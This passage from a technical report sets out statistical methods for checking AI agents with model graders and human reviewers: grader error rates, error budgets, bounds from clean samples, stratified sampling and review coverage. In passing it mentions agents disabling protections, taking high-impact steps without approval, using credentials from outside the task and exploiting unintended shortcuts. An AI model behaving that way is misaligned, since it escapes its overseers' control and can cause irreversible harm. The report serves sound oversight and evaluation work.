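Li tested how much a grader helps a team compare a new version of an agent with the old one. His main dataset covers 35 coding agents on 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. He also used customer-service agents and the expert-labelled web traces collected by Lù and colleagues. With 80 tasks labelled for both versions, adding the grader's verdicts narrowed the interval for the difference by only 5%.

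Two versions of an agent tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the difference between them depends on the few tasks where they diverge. Under simplifying assumptions, Li shows that the gain from using a grader shrinks by this factor:

(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*ₑ)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two versions' outcomes, and *r*ₑ is the correlation between the grader's errors on them. Suppose adding a grader improves the estimate for a single version as much as 39% more human labels would. If *r* is 0.7 and the grader's errors on the two versions are uncorrelated, adding it improves the estimate of the difference between them only as much as about 12% more labels would. A grader may therefore save some labelling when a team wants to know how often an agent causes harm, but much less when it wants to know whether an update made the agent safer.

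Li's results come from a single-author preprint, and for the coding tasks Li checked the grader against whether the patch passed the tests rather than against human labels. OpenAI had already found that some of those tests reject correct solutions, so some of the grader's apparent errors may be errors in the tests. Li says independent human review of the patches is still pending.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

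A team can also let the grader decide high-confidence cases and send the rest to people, as Datadog does when it reviews reference answers. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) added a statistical guarantee to this approach. The user sets a minimum rate of agreement with people, and the method calculates how confident a grader must be for its verdict to count. On part of the Chatbot Arena data, the method guaranteed over 80% agreement while deciding almost 80% of cases. However, it sends uncertain cases to stronger models rather than to people.

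Passing cases between language models and cheaper, specialised graders saves money but may correct few mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the two kinds of grader and found that the language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by one of the specialised graders. Passing cases from one kind to the other improved results only slightly.

In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a small model to estimate the probability that an agent succeeded. Runs with a low enough probability count as failures, runs with a high enough probability count as successes, and a person reads the rest. They test this rule on agent traces. The team sets an error budget, such as 10%, for the automated verdicts.

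The usual guarantee assumes that runs are independent, but evaluators often run several agents, or the same agent several times, on each task, and attempts at a hard task tend to fail together. One set of 512 web traces covered only 32 tasks. With a 20% error budget, the usual method allowed the grader to decide 98% of cases. When Gan and colleagues repeatedly drew new sets of tasks from the data, the error rate exceeded the budget in 17.5% of the draws, although the method was supposed to limit this to 5%.

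They solve this by resampling whole tasks when they choose the thresholds. With a 10% budget, the small grader could then decide about 30% of traces from tool-using agents and 59% from one set of web agents. The terminal sessions, which most resemble infrastructure work, did not qualify. Their 520 test traces came from only 13 tasks and carried about as much information as 30 independent traces. An infrastructure team would therefore learn more about its grader by labelling one run of each of 40 scenarios than by labelling 40 runs of one scenario.

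Most of these automatic verdicts marked a run as a failure, so the main risk is that they marked successful runs as failures. A safety evaluation needs verdicts that a run did no harm, and a 10% error budget is useless for those. If 4% of runs are harmful, a grader that marked every run harmless without reading any of them would be wrong only 4% of the time, which is within the budget. The budget has to be far below the rate of harm, and a team needs many more human labels to show that a grader meets it.

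A confidence rule also depends on the grader having seen the relevant evidence. In one of the code-repair datasets, hidden tests decided whether the agent had succeeded, but the trace didn't include their results, and none of the graders did well. A grader reading a trace of the orders database migration would face the same difficulty if nobody had counted the orders.

### When to check a grader again

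A new agent is the most important reason to collect new labels. Lee and colleagues argue that a team can reuse one set of labels for several agents, because the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the true rate changes. But the correction is valid only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a new agent also causes harm in 4% of runs, but it writes longer explanations that lower the grader's specificity from 0.95 to 0.92. The grader now flags about 10.9% of runs. Correcting with the old specificity gives a rate of 7.8%, which makes the new agent look almost twice as harmful as the old one.

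Li found that graders' error rates differed between agents. The graders accepted more of the failed patches when a more capable agent had written them, even on the same tasks. When he corrected a new version's score with labels from the previous version, instead of leaving it uncorrected, the typical error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. In the customer-service tasks, one grader reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the official score ignored.

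Fiedler found a similar reversal with exam questions. On biology, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A correction based on shared labels put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval well below zero. PPI++, using labels for each model, correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. The grader was barely better than chance at judging Gemma's answers, so its scores were of little use to any method. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, before relying on any corrected comparison.

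*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that a team should correct a score only where its labels cover the new agent's runs, and otherwise report a range of possible values. Nobody has yet run the paper's full procedure with live graders.

Changing the grader takes less work than changing the agent, because the old human labels still apply. The team reruns the new grader on the same labelled runs and recalculates its error rates. It should do this after any change to the model, the prompt, the checklist or the evidence the grader sees. Some teams also rerun a fixed set of labelled cases regularly to catch changes in the grader. This is useful, but the cases come from the old agent, so, as Li points out, they cannot reveal grading errors caused by a new agent's output.

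A new kind of scenario needs new labels even if the agent and the grader stay the same. In tests by Gan and colleagues, the strongest reasoning model qualified to decide 70% of the traces from one set of web agents but none of those from tool-using agents. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) shows that a capable grader can do poorly on unfamiliar material. On 292 web traces labelled by experts, language models recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs, though 77% to 89% of the runs they passed had succeeded. The models saw shortened text and no screenshots, which may partly explain the poor results. About 32% of the runs had succeeded, but a grader that recognised half of the successes, and was right about 80% of the runs it passed, would have reported a success rate of 20%.

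Adding a new family of hardware faults to *SREGym* would be such a change. The agreement rate from the expert's 100 labels combines all kinds of fault, so a grader could match the expert on wrong ports and missing settings but misjudge most diagnoses of a failing disk.

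## Choosing which runs people review

An evaluation with 90 scenarios, five agents and three attempts at each scenario produces 1,350 runs. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes per run, reading them all once takes 450 hours, or more than 11 working weeks for one person. Having two people score every run takes 900 hours. Few teams can spare an infrastructure engineer for that long, so they review only some of the runs. The claims they can make then depend on how they choose those runs.

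### How long a review takes

The 20 minutes is an assumption, but several projects have recorded how long their reviewers took. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers checked agents' work on industrial tasks for fabricated statements, with a model's verdict already attached to each trace. The annotators in *Counsel* judged whether the errors a model had flagged were real. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, had three experts find the mistake that caused each of 184 failed runs. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had annotators label every error in 148 traces, which researchers then rechecked in four more rounds. The last column applies each time to the 1,350 runs:

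| Project | Work | Minutes per trace | Hours for 1,350 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Final Answers* | Check a model's verdict | 8–12 | 180–270 |
| *Counsel* | Check flagged errors in customer-support and data-analysis runs | 20 and 30 | 450 and 675 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Find the decisive mistake, including discussion | about 27 | about 620 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Label every error in research and code-repair runs | 30 and 40 | 675 and 900 |
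| Deshpande and colleagues | The same, with four rechecks | 110 and 120 | 2,475 and 2,700 |

The slowest procedure takes at least nine times as long as the fastest, mostly because the reviewers had different tasks. Twenty minutes is realistic for checking somebody else's verdict but optimistic for finding every error from scratch. Checking verdicts also provides less information. Annotators in *Counsel* opened only traces in which a model had flagged something, so their labels can be used to measure how often the flags were right but not how many errors the model missed.

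Even the slower reviewers cannot have read everything. Patronus AI's *Introducing TRAIL* reports that these traces average over 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. That is roughly 150,000 words of ordinary English, or ten hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Much of a trace is formatting and repeated text, so skipping that text may do little harm, but in 40 minutes a reviewer can only search for problems.

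None of these projects covers live infrastructure. The nearest figure comes from *KRCA*. Before the video company Kuaishou deployed that system, its engineers took about 52 minutes on average to find the root cause of a failure by hand. A reviewer with a sound reference answer does not have to repeat that search for every run, so it makes sense to settle the reference answers first.

Engineers also cost more than the usual estimates assume. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the full procedure of Deshpande and colleagues costs about $38 per trace at $20 an hour. At $100 an hour, which is closer to what an experienced infrastructure engineer costs, the procedure would cost about $190 per trace and $259,000 for the whole evaluation.

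### How many clean runs support a claim

Suppose people read *n* randomly chosen runs and find no harm in any of them. If the true share of harmful runs is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact requirements: 29 clean runs for a rate below 10%, 299 for below 1% and 2,995 for below 0.1%. So 300 clean runs, which take 100 hours to read at 20 minutes each, support the claim "below 1%" but not "never". *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against concluding "never" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand on medical risks.

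The claim can be about these 1,350 runs or about the agents' future behavior. For these runs, the bound is slightly too cautious because sampling without replacement makes a clean sample a little less likely than the formula assumes (*SignalCount*, 2026). If a sample of 300 contains no harmful runs, then with 95% confidence at most 11 of the 1,350 (0.8%) are harmful.

Claims about the future are harder to support. Even if people read all 1,350 runs and found no harm, the upper bound on the agents' harm rate would be 0.22%, so this evaluation cannot establish a rate below 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves a general version of this: if harm is rarer than the available number of trials could detect, a clean result is not informative evidence of safety. The bound for each agent is higher, at 1.1%, because each has only 270 runs. Even if all of those runs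 were clean, the evaluation could not establish a harm rate below 1% for any single agent.

A single harmful run raises the number of reviews required from 299 to 473, so the team should fix the number in advance. If it stops after 299 clean runs but continues to 473 when the first 299 include one harmful run, an agent whose true rate of harmful runs is 1% would pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

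All these bounds assume that reviewers recognise every harmful run they see. If they catch only 60% of harmful runs, finding no harm in 300 runs gives a bound of 3 / (0.60 × 300), or 1.7%.

### Why repeated runs count for less

The bound also assumes that runs are independent, but the 15 runs of one scenario will tend to turn out alike, as repeated attempts did in the traces that Gan and colleagues studied. For *n* runs with *m* runs from each scenario, the variance of the estimated harm rate is approximately

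*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario. Dividing *n* by the second factor gives the number of independent runs that would carry the same information. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.3, with the bound that would follow if every run were clean:

| Runs read | Scenarios × runs of each | Equivalent independent runs | Approximate upper bound |
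|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20 × 15 | 58 | 5.2% |
| 300 | 60 × 5 | 136 | 2.2% |
| 1,350 | 90 × 15 | 260 | 1.2% |

Reading five runs from each of 60 scenarios takes as long as reading every run of 20 scenarios, but provides more than twice as many equivalent independent runs. Repeating the same scenarios soon adds little. With 90 scenarios and a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, the number of equivalent independent runs can never exceed 90/0.3 = 300, however many times the agents attempt each one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that when results within a group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as a single observation.

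*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends standard errors that allow for such groups, which a team can calculate from its own scores. This works for success rates, but not when reviewers find no harm, because identical results give no information about how harm clusters. It is then safest to count each scenario once. If all 90 are clean, the upper bound on harm is about 3.3% of scenarios.

Correlation weakens predictions about scenarios that nobody has tried, and those predictions are usually the reason for running the evaluation. It does not weaken the claim that at most 11 of the 1,350 runs are harmful, because that claim depends only on choosing the reviewed runs at random.

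Once a reviewer finds that an agent disabled a protection, reading its other attempts at the same scenario will show whether it does so every time. The team should leave these extra readings out of the estimated rate of harm, because it chose those attempts after finding a harmful one.

### Flagged and unflagged runs

Most runs in a random sample are harmless. If a model grader has already scored every run, the team can use the scores for stratified sampling, which divides the runs into groups, samples each group separately and weights each group's results by the group's size.

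Suppose the grader flags 60 of the 1,350 runs. People read all 60 and find 30 bad ones. They then read a random 150 of the other 1,290 and find one more. Each unflagged run they read stands for 1,290/150 = 8.6 runs, so the estimate is

30 + 1 × 8.6 = 38.6

or about 39 bad runs, 2.9% of the total.

The 30 bad runs in the flagged group are a full count, so they have no sampling error. The estimate of 8.6 bad runs in the unflagged group is based on a single bad run in the sample. If reviewers had found none in the sample, the estimated total would be 30, and if they had found two, it would be 47. An exact calculation gives a 95% interval of 1 to 44 bad runs in the unflagged group, so the total lies between 31 and 74 (2.3% to 5.5%). The usual formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives a total of 23 to 54. Its lower limit is impossible because reviewers have already found 31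 bad runs.

All of the sampling uncertainty in this example comes from the unflagged group. Even if reviewers had read just 30 of the flagged runs and found 15 bad ones, the flagged group would contribute only about a fifth of the variance. The upper limit comes down only when people read more unflagged runs. If they read another 150 and found one more bad run, the estimate would stay at 39 but the upper limit would fall below 60.

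This is still much better than ignoring the grader. A simple random sample of 210 runs would contain about six bad ones on average, and its interval would run from roughly 15 to 80. By the usual variance formula, matching the precision of these 210 runs would take about 490 randomly chosen ones, though that figure also depends on the one bad run in the unflagged sample.

Teams often read far too few unflagged runs. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checked three graders by having a person read ten runs for each: four the grader had flagged, three it had not and three borderline cases. The study followed good practice by hiding the grader's verdicts from the reviewer and weighting the results back to the full set of runs. But three unflagged runs are far too few to show how often a grader misses bad runs. Even if all three were clean, as many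 as 63% of the unflagged runs could be bad.

Even larger samples can give imprecise estimates. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. The researchers still had trouble reaching their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of how many violations the scanner caught had wide intervals. The same would happen here. With an estimated 39 bad runs (interval 31 to 74), the grader's sensitivity could be anywhere between 41% and 97%.

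### Dividing the reviewers' time

How many runs to read from each group depends on its size, on how mixed its results are and on the cost of a review. The most precise estimate for a given budget comes from making each sample proportional to

*N* × *S* / √*c*

where *N* is the number of runs in the group, *S* is the standard deviation of their results and *c* is the cost of reviewing one run. For a yes-or-no result, *S* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when half of the runs are bad. *TS-Neyman* (2026) credits the version with equal costs to Jerzy Neyman's work of 1934.

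For the flagged runs in the example, *N* × *S* is 60 × 0.5 = 30. For the unflagged runs, it is 1,290 × 0.081, or about 105. If every review takes the same time, 47 of the 210 reviews (22%) should go to flagged runs. If a flagged run takes twice as long to review, the share falls to 17%. A team would normally read all 60 flagged runs anyway, because it wants to find and fix the bad runs as well as count them. The rule is more useful for deciding how many unflagged runs to read, because people would intuitively choose far too few.

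Nobody knows *S* before the reading starts. The method in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) therefore starts with ten reviews from each group and uses the results to divide the remaining budget. If all ten unflagged runs were clean, the estimated *S* would be zero and the rule would assign that group no more reviews. The method prevents this by adding half a bad run and half a clean run to each group's count, so zero bad runs in ten count as 0.5 in 11, or 4.5%. In the example, about nine-tenths of the remaining reviews would then go to unflagged runs. That is more than the ideal share, but erring in this direction is safer.

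But a pilot of ten is very noisy. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Cai and Rafi that a small pilot can make this kind of allocation less efficient than an even split. Other groupings may also save less than the grader's flags did above, because the saving is large only when the groups separate good runs from bad ones well. On ordinary language-model tests, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found that dividing the reviews evenly or by group size gave an average squared error about 91% as large as a simple random sample's. Accounting for the variation within groups lowered this to about 84%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) found that a stratified design cut the number of human reviews by at most 12.9% in its two-group example.

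The overall harm rate is also easier to estimate than a difference between agents. The 150 reviews of unflagged runs come to 30 per agent. The agent that produced the one bad run would appear to have 8.6 more bad runs than the others, only because that run happened to be sampled.

### Scarce specialists, long traces and stale labels

Some runs need reviewers with specialist knowledge. If 12 of the 90 scenarios concern databases, they produce 180 runs, and two database specialists would each need 60 hours to score them all. A company may employ only two such specialists, who must also keep its databases running.

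In *CodeTracer* (2026), one annotator labelled all 15 runs of a task, one from each combination of model and agent program. The annotator had to learn the task only once and could compare the agents directly. A second annotator labelled a random 15% of the traces, and agreement on the step where the critical error occurred had a kappa of 0.73. Assigning all runs of a task to one person is a sensible use of a scarce specialist, but a lenient annotator would score every run of that task leniently, so the second annotator should label some runs from every task.

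Reviewers are also tempted to leave out the longest traces. Zhang and colleagues excluded most of one task set because its logs were too complex to annotate. They were studying how failures arise, so the omission mainly limits the range of their examples. A similar omission could seriously bias an estimate of harm, because an agent that struggles for hundreds of steps has more chances to try something dangerous. A team can instead put long runs in a separate group. If those runs take four times as long to read, the allocation rule halves their sampling rate, but reviewers still read some of them.

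Summaries can make long traces easier to review. In *LongRCA Bench*, a model summarized each part of a run without indicating where the root cause was, and the students had to support their labels with evidence from the original trace. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading only the start and end of some transcripts, or a few turns around an event of interest. Partial reading helps a team learn how its agents behave, but it isn't enough to declare a run harmless, because a harmful action such as a deletion may be in the part nobody read.

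These results apply to only one version of an agent. If a team reads 300 clean runs and the vendor then replaces the model, the team has to spend another 100 hours on review before it can claim "below 1%" for the new version. The mix of failures can also change. *Wink* (2026), which tracked coding agents in production, found that Claude Opus 4.5 strayed from its instructions less than Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops more often and made more failed tool calls. A team that divided its reviews according to the old agent's failures would review the wrong runs from the new one.

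Ma and colleagues avoid relabelling by generating escape-room puzzles together with their solutions, so a program can label every step whenever a new model attempts them. Verifiers can likewise check the end state of infrastructure automatically, and a team should rerun them for every new version. People should still read some successful runs, because 7.7% to 30.4% of failed actions, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the agents went on to solve.

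### Runs that always get a person

For some scenarios, a team should guarantee human review rather than rely on random sampling. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) sorts real incidents by root cause. One category is acting on the wrong target. Another, "unchecked authority", covers agents that did roughly what they were asked but took a high-impact step that a human process would have held for approval. A grader looking for disobedience could easily pass a run with unchecked authority, and the verifier may pass it too.

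People should read every run of a scenario in which an agent could permanently destroy data, use credentials from outside the task, expose private information or mistake production for a test system. The expected number of harmful runs may be small, but *R-BED* rightly says that a small expected value does not make an irreversible harm acceptable.

If ten of the 90 scenarios are of this kind, they produce 150 runs. Suppose the grader flags 50 of the remaining 1,200, and people read all 150 runs from the ten scenarios, the 50 flagged runs, and a random 150 of the other 1,150. Reading these 350 runs takes about 117 hours, compared with 450 hours for every run. Having a second person score a fifth of them adds 23 hours. Because people read every run from the most dangerous scenarios, sampling can't cause them to miss a harmful one there, though a careless reviewer could still overlook it.

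Some other runs are worth reviewing because they look odd. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* recommends reading transcripts that hit a limit or a tool error, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. Such runs can reveal broken scenarios. If a team reads all of them, it can treat them as another group and count each run once. Mixing them into the random sample would distort the estimated harm rate.

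### When changes outnumber reviewers

Software companies already have the same shortage of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

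The company approached its target after ten months. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with at least one written human comment, which He and colleagues call substantive review, fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

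The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The share of pull requests that received a written comment fell, but the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, which implies that about two-thirds more received a written comment than before. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

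The merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, stayed roughly flat, drifting from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. Together, these figures are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that.

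These figures are not evidence that the lost review was unnecessary. Like an approval rate, a merge rate can stay high because reviewers have become more lenient. A revert shows only that somebody noticed a problem and chose to undo the change. Counting reverts therefore misses hidden defects, problems engineers fixed another way, and code that will be hard to maintain. The company's own label for AI-written changes may also have appeared more often on safer changes.

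A flat failure rate also hides growth in the number of failures. At the usage reached in April 2026, reverts per developer had risen to 1.4 times their earlier level, although reverts had fallen as a share of all changes. For infrastructure, the count often matters more than the share. If one change in 1,000 causes an outage and agents triple the number of changes, outages also triple.

The study covered code changes at one company with unusually generous AI budgets, not an evaluation of agents. But the company's reviewers spread their attention more thinly without anyone having to decide which changes could safely go unread. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review. The company could then check that decision by having engineers examine a random sample of the changes that no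 person had reviewed. If they examined 300 and found no serious defect, the company could put the rate of serious defects among the unreviewed changes below about 1%, provided the engineers were good at finding them.
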